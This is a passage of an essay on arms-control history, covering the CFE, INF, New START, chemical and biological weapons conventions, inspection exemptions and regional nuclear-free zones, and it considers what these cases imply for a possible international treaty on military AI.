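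The treaty also limited where Russia, as the Soviet Union's main successor, could keep forces within its own borders. It could have only 700 tanks in active units in two military districts on its northern and southern flanks. The defence minister, Pavel Grachev, said in 1993 that these limits had to change, and Russia exceeded them when they took effect in 1995, during its war in Chechnya. In 1996 the parties redrew the flank zone to cover less of Russia. Davis (1997), in *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty Flank Document*, told senators considering the change that the parties had already eliminated more than 53,000 pieces of equipment. The flank limits are hard to interpret as a precedent, because Russia broke them and then persuaded the other parties to relax them, but they hindered Russia enough that it spent three years trying to change them.

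Defining the area by a 1990 map caused trouble later. Baker had explained that the treaty had to cover Soviet forces in the Baltic republics because otherwise the Soviet Union would have an incentive to mass them there. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent in 1991, they chose not to join, and the parties agreed that their land was no longer in the area. After all three joined NATO in 2004, Russia complained that the treaty put no limits on forces there, the same gap Baker had wanted to prevent the Soviet Union from exploiting.

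An updated treaty, signed in 1999, would have replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO states refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. The United States suspended it a month later under the rule about changed circumstances, arguing in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine had radically transformed the treaty's obligations.

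### Missiles that counted only on land

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two states had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and each state's inspectors had checked the other's destruction work.

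The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles applied worldwide. An earlier proposal would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia, but the launchers were mobile and could have returned to Europe. The worldwide ban prevented either side from evading the limits by moving missiles to another region, which the later CFE treaty did not do for the weapons it covered.

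The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union could still deploy missiles of similar range on ships, submarines and aircraft. The United States destroyed 443 ground-launched cruise missiles, while its navy kept the Tomahawk, a closely related missile with a similar range.

Even so, this treaty is strong evidence against the premise. The most important missiles on both sides were modern and already deployed. NATO governments began stationing the American ones in 1983 despite enormous protests, which they would hardly have done for weapons they considered unimportant. Each side had other weapons that could reach the same targets, but that does not show that the missiles were unvalued. Almost every weapon has some substitute, so by that standard almost no treaty could count against the premise. The substitutes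 were also imperfect, since the American Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, much faster than any cruise missile or bomber.

China never joined the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it built a large force of missiles in the range the treaty banned. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, citing the Russian missile, though American officials had also complained that China was free to build missiles that the United States could not. Sixteen days later, the United States fired a version of the Tomahawk from a launcher on land. The test suggests that the treaty had changed American conduct, since the United States already had the missile and evidently wanted to launch it from land.

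### The warheads that New START counted

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2018. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons that each side could use to strike the other's homeland. A deployed warhead is one mounted on a missile or counted for a bomber in service. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

New START left out warheads in storage and all short-range nuclear weapons. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* puts each country's total at around 4,000 warheads, so the main limit applied to well under half of them. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

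Few governments have military options they value more than deployed strategic weapons, yet the United States and Russia agreed to limit theirs. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told NPR in *For the first time in decades* (2026) that each side had about 12,000 such warheads pointed at the other at the height of the Cold War. New START was the last in a series of agreements that reduced that number. Each side inspected the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases, and over fifteen years they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of their weapons.

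It is partly plausible that, in the treaty's final years, neither side wanted more than 1,550 warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. A state that stays within a limit after suspending the treaty may not have wanted to exceed it, or it may have stayed there because the other side did. Experts told Reuters that each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years, so the limit held both below what they could field.

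### A ban on a whole category

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) has the narrowest exclusions. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins that have no "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Armed forces are not exempt, although the convention has no inspectors to check compliance. A military laboratory may grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but may not put it in a weapon.

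The American decision to join fits the premise, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, after officials concluded that they were of limited military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined too, but it secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian research institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and no leader admitted what had happened until President Boris Yeltsin did in 1992.

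Strictly speaking, the Soviet Union's membership refutes the second premise, because a great power consented to a total ban on an option it valued. But this doesn't help the case for arms control, because the Soviet Union gave up little by consenting when nobody could check what it did. It might well have refused to join if the convention had allowed inspections. If it had insisted on an exemption, the other parties would at least have known what it meant to keep. The case shows that consent to an unverified ban is poor evidence of a state's intentions, whether or not the ban has exemptions.

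### What reciprocity explains

The sceptic's second premise is too strong as stated. The INF treaty removed missiles that both sides had paid for, deployed and defended in public. New START limited the strategic forces both sides relied on most, and the CFE treaty required the Soviet Union to cut its army over its generals' objections. These cases better fit a weaker premise, that great powers limit forces they value when a rival accepts a limit that seems worth as much and each can check that the other complies.

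Concessions can be worth as much to each side without being equal in size. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF treaty, but in return the United States eliminated the Pershing II. Under the CFE treaty the Soviet Union gave up far more than the United States, which had little to offer except a ceiling on NATO's forces when NATO was about to grow stronger by comparison. The CFE treaty is the least reciprocal of the three, and it required a Soviet government that badly wanted to cut its military spending and improve relations with the West.

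The weaker premise also explains why the treaties ended. American officials argued that the United States should not have to keep limits that Russia was breaking or had abandoned, in both the INF and CFE treaties. China's absence mattered for a similar reason, because a limit between two states is worth less to each as a third builds up its forces.

The change matters to the sceptic's larger argument because great powers that refused every limit on forces they valued could never join a treaty covering military AI. If they instead require reciprocity and verification, such a treaty is possible in principle, though verification may be hard to achieve.

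### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump gave no formal answer. On the day it expired, Trump called it a badly negotiated deal and said American experts should work on a better one. He also wants China to take part. Russia said it assumed neither side had any obligations under the treaty any longer.

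*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to New START. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two sides were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration contains no arms-control commitments. The Greek news site Newsbomb, which published the text, noted that it does not mention artificial intelligence either.

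A reciprocal limit is harder to design for three states than for two. China has an estimated 600 warheads, and it argues that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, which the United States would not want to endorse. China has no reason to accept a freeze at present numbers, because it would make China's inferiority permanent.

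Limits on launchers might be easier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who notes that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills all its launchers. The United States, Russia and China could therefore observe that limit voluntarily without China giving anything up. By the sceptic's standard this would be a very weak commitment, at least for China, and the Council warns that it could become unstable without formal verification. The Council thinks the three are more likely, in the short term, to agree to notify one another before missile launches. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia. China also voluntarily warned the United States before two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

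## Why powerful states keep military sites out of inspection

Great powers have limited forces they valued when a rival accepted a comparable limit and each side could check the other's compliance. Checking often means letting foreigners into military sites, which armed forces dislike. Drafters have therefore written exceptions that leave a rule in force but limit who may check compliance with it. The broadest of these, the national-security exclusion, lets a state withhold sites, information or activities from inspectors.

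In the invented drone treaty, Corvia kept its heavy drones in a shed that no inspector could enter. A national-security exclusion would let Corvia lawfully keep inspectors out. The drones would still breach the treaty, but the other parties would struggle to detect the breach.

### The American agreements with the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only its non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards. During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that safeguards would raise their nuclear industries' costs and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, Secretary of State Powell (2002) calls this offer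 critical to winning over both countries. Britain made a similar offer the same month, and the other three nuclear-weapon states later made voluntary agreements too.

The American offer became a formal agreement in 1977. Under the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and may "add facilities to or remove facilities from that list as it deems appropriate". The IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. By the early 2000s the United States had listed more than 200 licensed facilities, and four that the IAEA had selected were sending the agency accounting data. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) adds that the United States had requested every inspection since 1993, to safeguard weapons material it no longer needed.

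After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons, partly near sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA responded with a model Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places. The United States signed its own version in 1998. It contains the whole model text, but Article 1.b lets the United States exclude any case where applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to associated places and information. According to Powell, the United States has "sole discretion" to decide what qualifies.

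American law and military rules have strengthened the exclusion. Under the U.S. Code, the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or open one to inspection under the protocol. *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) states that the Defense Department "will not declare any activity". If officials lack the information to decide whether a facility is sensitive, they exclude it until they can decide. The exclusion also covers civilian facilities if inspecting them could give the IAEA access to a nearby defence site.

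This wide exclusion does not defeat the protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid the United States to make nuclear weapons, so the excluded sites contain nothing that the protocol is meant to find. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that there was "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here". The United States joined to set an example and to help the IAEA improve its methods.

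The same exclusion would be far more damaging in a treaty that limited the United States itself. If a treaty capped the size of AI training runs and included this exclusion, a government could carry out a prohibited run at a military computing centre, or at a commercial centre next door, and lawfully refuse inspectors access to both.

### Inspecting a base without learning its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) is a better guide, because it bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the five great powers. A member that suspects a violation at a site in another member's territory may request a short-notice visit there, called a challenge inspection. The rules appear in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

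The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. After the team arrives, the state has up to 36 hours to bring it to the site, and the two sides may negotiate for another 72 hours over the site's perimeter. The state can therefore delay entry for four and a half days. During the negotiations, the inspectors watch the exits, take air and soil samples and may check departing lorries, but not people or their private cars.

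Once inspectors are inside a site, the convention provides for managed access, which lets the host conceal secrets unrelated to the inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

Inspectors might suspect that a hangar now housing a secret aircraft once held nerve agent. The base commander can cover the aircraft while they swab the floor. The test shows whether the swab contains nerve agent, but nothing about the aircraft's coating. If the inspectors doubt that the covered object is an aircraft, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting a corner of the cover.

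The convention gives the host the right to take "such measures as are necessary to protect national security". But the host may not use this right "to conceal evasion of its obligations", and if it gives less than full access, it must try to resolve the suspicion in another way. The American exclusion from IAEA inspection imposes no such duty.

Congress went further than managed access in the 1998 law it passed to carry out the convention. Under the U.S. Code, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. If a site's owner refuses consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant. The Code also forbids sending samples for analysis to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States".

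The warrant rule has some basis in the convention, which allows for constitutional limits on searches. The president's power to refuse entry is much harder to defend. The convention requires that the inspected state "shall provide access" and leaves only the extent and nature of that access to negotiation. The United States could argue that refusing entry is sometimes a "necessary" measure, but the convention grants the right to take such measures "under managed access", which presupposes some access. Using the power would therefore probably breach the convention, and American law would not excuse the breach.

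The ban on exporting samples is less drastic, since inspectors could still have them analysed in the United States. But the accusing state would have to trust an analysis done on the accused state's territory, and every other member could demand the same arrangement. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these provisions have not been tested in one.

### The transparency-security trade-off

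*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers the most developed explanation of why a state that means to comply with a treaty might still refuse inspectors. It argues that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. In Coe and Vaynman's account, an arms race is expensive, so both sides would do better to settle on the outcome they expect from it and save the money. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, does not fully explain this, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

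In a simplified version of their model, Belmar wants to stop Corvia from building a new weapon. It rewards Corvia with concessions on their disputes and withdraws the reward if it finds that Corvia has been arming. Corvia has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that Belmar detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that Belmar can offer, which comes from the costs that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what Corvia would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is what Corvia can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. (The full model also discounts future gains.)

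Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If the weapon is slow to build, with λ at 0.1, the condition becomes 2 + 18τ ≥ 9, so Belmar needs a detection chance of at least 39 per cent. If Corvia can build the weapon twice as fast, with λ at 0.2, the condition becomes 4 + 16τ ≥ 19, so Belmar needs a detection chance of at least 94 per cent.

But Belmar also learns more about Corvia's defences from closer inspection. At some point Belmar would know so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Suppose it reaches that point once inspections have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The two states can then ban the slow weapon but not the fast one. Corvia would refuse the inspections needed for the fast weapon even if it did not intend to build it.

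A state does not need inspectors if it can learn enough with its own spies and satellites, and Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that could be monitored this way. Between the world wars, the great powers likewise limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but these would have required inspections because factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Inspections had worked in Germany, where the victors of the First World War imposed them, but Britain would not accept them for itself. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and British officials feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it if it learned of the shortages.

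Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the dispute ended in a war.

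The INF treaty shows that negotiators can reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own plants on those terms. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory would use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

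### Is monitoring really the main obstacle?

These cases are good evidence that the trade-off exists. Coe and Vaynman also claim that it is the main reason arms control is rare, which is harder to show. They calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

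Politics may also determine how dangerous inspections seem. In the mid-1980s, before the INF treaty, a new Soviet leader wanted better relations with the West, and the leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. According to the New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible. If so, a government may decide that it wants an agreement before it finds that it can accept inspectors.

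The account of Iraq has a similar weakness. Coe and Vaynman write that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off, but their evidence includes the American campaign to overthrow Saddam, which suggests that the United States wanted more than disarmament.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that two adversaries must be open to a deal before anyone needs to work out how to enforce it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". The INF treaty and New START show that this dismissal is too strong. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer periods.

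Coe and Vaynman would argue that even a hostile state should prefer to get what it wants without paying for an arms race. This holds if both sides agree on who would win the race, as their model assumes. With a new technology, each side may expect to win, and then no bargain will satisfy both, however good the inspections are. The United States and China could easily be in this position over AI.

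### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to lose the civilian ones. They argue that control is hardest when the two kinds of use look alike and the technology is widely integrated into armed forces and the economy. These conditions worsen the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. If inspectors cannot easily tell military use from civilian use, they have to look more closely, and if the technology is widespread, they will see more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

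A battleship is easy to monitor by both tests, while a 1930s aircraft factory was hard to monitor. The stages of making a single weapon can also differ in how easy they are to monitor. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material requires a few large, slow plants. A state can turn it into bombs quickly at any one of many military bases, disguised as work on ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to all of those bases.

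Finished AI models are hard to find and hard to inspect without exposing secrets. An inspector who examined an intelligence agency's copy of a model closely enough to learn its purpose might also learn whom the agency was watching. The large computing facilities used for training are easier to find, but they may look the same from outside whether they are training a weapons system or a translation service. This is one reason for proposals to monitor the chips instead.

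The chemical industry is a partial counterexample. Its products are used throughout the economy, and many of its plants could be adapted to make weapons, yet members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept routine inspections of commercial plants. This is easier to accept because inspectors can use a chemical test to answer a narrow question without learning much else. AI inspectors would need something equivalent. However, by 1993, when the convention opened for signature, the great powers arguably had little use for chemical weapons, so they were less tempted to cheat and less worried that others would. The comparison shows that dual use does not rule out inspection, but states may still refuse it for a technology they want as much as AI.

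### Exemptions as the price of membership

Drafters may also grant exclusions to get states to join. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. They call a treaty deep if it requires a large departure from what its members would otherwise do. A treaty that needs many states' consent tends to require only what the least willing will accept, so treaties with more members are usually shallower.

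The American protocol with the IAEA fits this only partly. The United States took on very limited duties, which *22 USC 8101* describes as "completely voluntary", and this helped persuade other states to accept much more extensive ones. Powell reports that the American signature was a significant factor in many states' early decisions to accept the protocol. By March 2002, 61 states had signed, and two years later the Senate Foreign Relations Committee counted 81. Powell and the committee were both arguing for ratification and had reason to exaggerate the signature's influence, but many non-nuclear states had in fact urged the United States to accept the model protocol voluntarily.

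This bargain worked because the other states' complaint was partly commercial. They wanted American nuclear companies to bear the same burden as their own, and inspections of civilian plants could achieve that. They had already accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States would keep its nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that exempted American and Chinese military work might reassure foreign AI companies in the same way, but it would not reassure a government that feared how either country's armed forces might use AI.

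One objection to the depth argument is that shallow treaties can deepen over time. The 1998 protocol required the United States to declare more than the 1977 agreement had, but it kept the exclusion. Another objection is that a treaty does not always need many members. The INF treaty was much deeper than the protocol, and it had only two parties when it took effect. A demanding AI treaty could start with only two or three states and still cover most frontier development, provided that those states were willing to join.

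### The American case against a treaty

Some American analysts reject a binding AI treaty with or without exclusions. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States leads in AI and that this lead supports its security and prosperity. They argue that a treaty would hold the United States back while its rivals caught up, because such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which cheat when their interests require it. Checking compliance would probably require deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which they think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on scarce and bulky components that inspectors can monitor.

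The secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports McBride and Thierer's point about cheating. But nobody could inspect for compliance with the biological weapons ban, and the Soviet Union did destroy the missiles covered by the INF treaty while American inspectors watched. McBride and Thierer's argument is therefore much stronger against an unverified treaty, or one that bound only the United States, than against a reciprocal one that either side could leave if the other cheated.

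Nuclear monitoring was harder than it is sometimes made to sound. The superpowers disagreed about inspections for decades, and they reached the INF treaty only after redesigning the inspections to reveal less. An AI agreement could likewise limit something that inspectors can check without reading a model's code, such as the amount of computing power used to train the model.

The more serious difficulty is speed, because a rival might train a decisive system in secret before the United States could catch it and leave the treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, λ might be high for AI, so inspections would have to be very good. McBride and Thierer say the cost of training advanced models is falling quickly. If they are right, more facilities will be able to train them, and inspectors will have to check more places to be equally sure that nobody is cheating.

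## Whether regional bans change what major states do

A state can sign, ratify and obey a treaty without changing what it does. The nuclear-weapon states have made 17 of the 25 possible ratifications of the no-use protocols to the regional bans. None of them has used or tested a nuclear weapon in a zone after ratifying that zone's protocols. This record doesn't show how much, if at all, the bans changed what those states did.

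### Measuring a difference

A treaty's effect on a state is the difference between what the state did and what it would have done without the treaty, but researchers can observe only what the state did.

Suppose Corvia, a party to the invented drone treaty, keeps three heavy drones in its shed on the island, in breach of the treaty, but would have kept thirty without it. Farrow, another party, keeps none there and never wanted any. A researcher who measured success by compliance would count Corvia as a failure and Farrow as a success, even though the treaty kept 27 Corvian drones off the islands and had no effect on Farrow.

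Ratification counts have a similar weakness, because states tend to join treaties that require what they already intend to do. Mpofu-Walsh (2021), in *Ratifying Rarotonga & Pelindaba*, argues that the regional zones have won far more support from the nuclear-weapon states than the 2017 global ban treaty has. This is true of signatures. But he also urges the United States to ratify the South Pacific and African protocols because it has "much to gain, and little to lose". If the United States does have little to lose, its ratification would be poor evidence of restraint.

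Governments also sign for reasons unrelated to the subject of the treaty. In 1995 the United States wanted other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Mpofu-Walsh recounts that the lead US negotiator, Thomas Graham, promised ten South Pacific governments that the United States would ratify the Rarotonga protocols if they supported the extension. The treaty was extended, and the United States signed the protocols the next year but never ratified them.

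Better evidence comes from inside governments. Documents may show that officials dropped a plan because of the treaty, or accepted a disadvantage to comply with it. The evidence is stronger if conduct changed after the treaty, not before, and only in the places it covered. Such evidence can establish that a treaty had an effect in one case, but not how common such effects are. Statistical comparisons of many states could in principle measure the typical effect, but only if researchers can find nonmembers that otherwise resemble the members.

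### Nuclear depth bombs in the South Atlantic

The Falklands War produced the best-documented case for the regional bans. Argentina invaded the islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Two aircraft carriers and two frigates sailed with nuclear depth bombs, anti-submarine weapons that British warships routinely carried at the time. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, and the small group of ministers running the war had not known this.

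Britain ratified both protocols to the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1969. In 1982, its promise not to use nuclear weapons did not protect Argentina, where the treaty was not yet in force. But the protocol on territories forbade Britain to deploy nuclear weapons in the Falklands, regardless of what Argentina had ratified. In a written answer in July 1982, the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd said that this duty covered the islands' territorial waters and airspace, but that the treaty was not in force in the rest of the South Atlantic because some countries in the region had not ratified it (Hansard 1982). British territorial waters then extended three miles from the coast.

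Officials in London disagreed about whether to unload the weapons from the ships. Declassified UK, an investigative news site, describes a National Archives file in which the Foreign Office asks for their removal and the Navy refuses. The Navy wanted to keep them in case the Soviet Union entered the war. The Ministry of Defence feared that Argentina might sink a ship carrying them, which could spread radioactive material or let Argentina recover nuclear technology. The Foreign Office also worried about Tlatelolco. According to the archive's summary of a note in *Operation Corporate* by Webb, a private secretary at the Ministry of Defence, the foreign secretary firmly backed unloading while the defence secretary wanted to postpone the decision.

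Ministers decided on 8 April to remove the weapons, then reversed the decision three days later. The archive's summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Operation Corporate* indicates that officials thought the weapons could in principle be unloaded at Ascension Island, during a planned 24-hour stop on the fleet's way south, without delaying the operation. The Navy objected that unloading them would cause a delay and could not be kept secret. According to the summary of a draft paper, *Removal of Nuclear Weapons from the Task Group* (1982), the Chiefs of Staff recommended moving the weapons to the carriers, which had the best-protected magazines.

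According to Lawrence Freedman's official history, cited by Declassified UK, Thatcher then insisted that no ship carrying nuclear weapons enter the three-mile territorial waters, because doing so would be a "potential breach" of Tlatelolco.

By the middle of May the carrier *Hermes* had 18 of the weapons, the carrier *Invincible* had 12 and the supply ship *Regent* had one. Some may have been inert copies, which the Navy carried to measure wear. All three ships were inside Britain's exclusion zone, which extended 200 nautical miles from the centre of the islands. This contradicts the Ministry of Defence's claim, made in its first public admission and reported in MercoPress' *RN vessels with nuclear weapons in Falklands conflict* (2003), that the weapons had never reached the combat zone. The ministry also said that the weapons had never entered any Latin American country's territorial waters,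 and nothing in Declassified UK's description of the file contradicts that.

### What the three-mile limit changed

The clearest sign that the limit affected operations is the movement of weapons between supply ships. Two supply ships, *Fort Austin* and *Resource*, had taken the frigates' weapons, but commanders needed both ships for the landings. The fleet's commander decided to move the weapons so that the ships could take part, according to the archive's summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Deployment of Nuclear Weapons within the Falklands Task Group*. *Resource* transferred its last depth bombs to *Regent* in mid-May before going to work near the islands. *Regent* returned them to *Resource* before it had to go close to shore on 26 May.

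For these transfers, crews had to move nuclear weapons between ships in the South Atlantic during a war, and they damaged seven of the containers, though not the weapons. If the government went to this trouble because of the treaty, then the treaty changed its behavior.

That condition is hard to establish, because safety was also a reason for the transfers. Ships near the islands were more exposed to Argentine aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had worried from the start about losing a weapon. In 2010 a ministry spokesman said the transfers were "for safety reasons and to meet our obligations under the Treaty of Tlatelolco", according to Belgrano Inquiry's *BRITISH USE OF NUCLEAR WEAPONS*, a page on a campaign website. The ministry had an obvious interest in mentioning the treaty, but Freedman's account of Thatcher's instruction supports the claim that it was a reason.

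The treaty most plausibly set a firm limit where caution alone would have left the decision to commanders. The limit probably restricted the Navy very little, because the carriers stayed well to the east of the islands to avoid Argentine missiles and had no reason to come within three miles of the coast. Britain also kept the option it valued, having the weapons with the fleet in case of a Soviet attack. Ministers ordered the weapons home on 28 May, but by then Argentine aircraft had sunk several British ships.

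Even so, the case suggests that great powers do not always ignore such rules in wartime. Thatcher applied the limit even though Britain was fighting a state that had not itself accepted the treaty, and no inspector could have checked what was aboard.

The regional agency that supervises Tlatelolco had little influence on any of this. *Tlatelolco Tested* (Musto, 2015) uses the agency's archives to reconstruct its conference of May 1983. Argentina accused Britain there of breaking the treaty by sending nuclear-armed ships and nuclear-powered submarines. The British observer replied that "at least the United Kingdom has obligations", whereas Argentina had not ratified the treaty. He denied any violation but would not disclose where the weapons had been. The United States had written to the agency beforehand to press for an outcome that favoured Britain, and France repeated Britain's arguments.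 The Soviet Union, which had publicly accused Britain of carrying nuclear weapons, did not mention the subject.

The conference noted Argentina's allegations "with concern" and also noted the British denial. It could hardly have done more, since it had no way to find out what the ships had carried. Musto thinks the agency was still useful as a place where Argentina and Brazil could cooperate on nuclear questions. If so, the war strengthened the ban among Latin American states but gave the agency no power over Britain.

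Argentina's foreign ministry later raised the possibility of a British breach again and asked for assurance that no nuclear weapons remained in sunken ships or on the seabed, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Argentina pressures UK over deployment of nuclear weapons in Malvinas conflict*.

### France finishes its tests and joins

Between 1966 and 1996, France exploded almost 200 nuclear devices at Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. By the time South Pacific governments signed the Treaty of Rarotonga in August 1985, France was the only state still testing in the region, and they wrote the treaty's protocol on testing mainly with France in mind.

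In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice over fallout from its atmospheric tests. The court told France to avoid spreading fallout on the two countries' territory while it considered the case. France did not appear in court and went on testing. In 1974 French leaders announced that future tests would take place underground, and the court ruled that these public statements legally bound France. The ruling made the change harder to reverse, though it did not cause it.

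The Treaty of Rarotonga did not stop France's underground tests. France carried out dozens more after 1985 and declined to sign the treaty's protocols. President François Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992, shortly after the Cold War ended. In June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight further tests, which he said France needed to confirm that its weapons were reliable and to develop computer simulations that could replace testing.

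In protest, rioters burned part of the airport in Tahiti, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and the South Pacific Forum, the regional organisation, suspended its formal dialogue with France. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its earlier case against France, but the court refused because that case had concerned atmospheric tests. In October 1995, while France was still testing, France, Britain and the United States announced that they would sign the Rarotonga protocols in the first half of 1996. France carried out its sixth and last test on 27 January 1996, and all three countries signed on 25 March.

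France therefore finished its tests in the South Pacific before it promised to stop testing there. It probably signed when it did because the programme was complete, rather than ending the programme because of the treaty. By August 1995 France had also said it would support a worldwide ban on all nuclear tests, which governments were then negotiating.

The evidence that protest mattered is somewhat stronger, since France stopped at six tests instead of eight. But Chirac had announced eight as a maximum, and the French government said it had the data it needed. The treaty may have strengthened the protests by giving the region's governments a common rule to cite, but they had objected just as strongly to French tests before it existed, so it is hard to give the treaty much credit.

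The protocol could still matter, because a French government that wanted to test in Polynesia again would first have to withdraw from it. It would also have to abandon the 1996 worldwide test ban, which France has ratified, and rebuild the test site it has dismantled. The missing test site is probably the largest of these obstacles.

### Deployments that did not happen

There seems to be no documented case of a nuclear power removing weapons from a base, or cancelling a planned deployment there, because of a regional ban. The British transfers of 1982 come closest.

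The United States removed tactical nuclear weapons from its ships after 1991, and Britain had removed its nuclear depth bombs by 1993. These weapons could once have entered the regional zones, but both countries removed them worldwide, including from the North Atlantic and the Mediterranean, where no zone existed. The end of the Cold War therefore explains the removals much better than the zones do. New Zealand kept American warships out through national law, not the regional treaty.

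This is roughly what one would expect from how the treaties were negotiated. The nuclear powers made sure that the bans did not restrict transit, and they resisted applying the bans to places like Diego Garcia. Mpofu-Walsh identifies "operational flexibility" as the main strategic obstacle to American ratification of the South Pacific and African protocols. In his account, the United States does not want to use or test nuclear weapons in either region but wants to be free to carry them through. The protocols would therefore mostly forbid things it has no plans to do.

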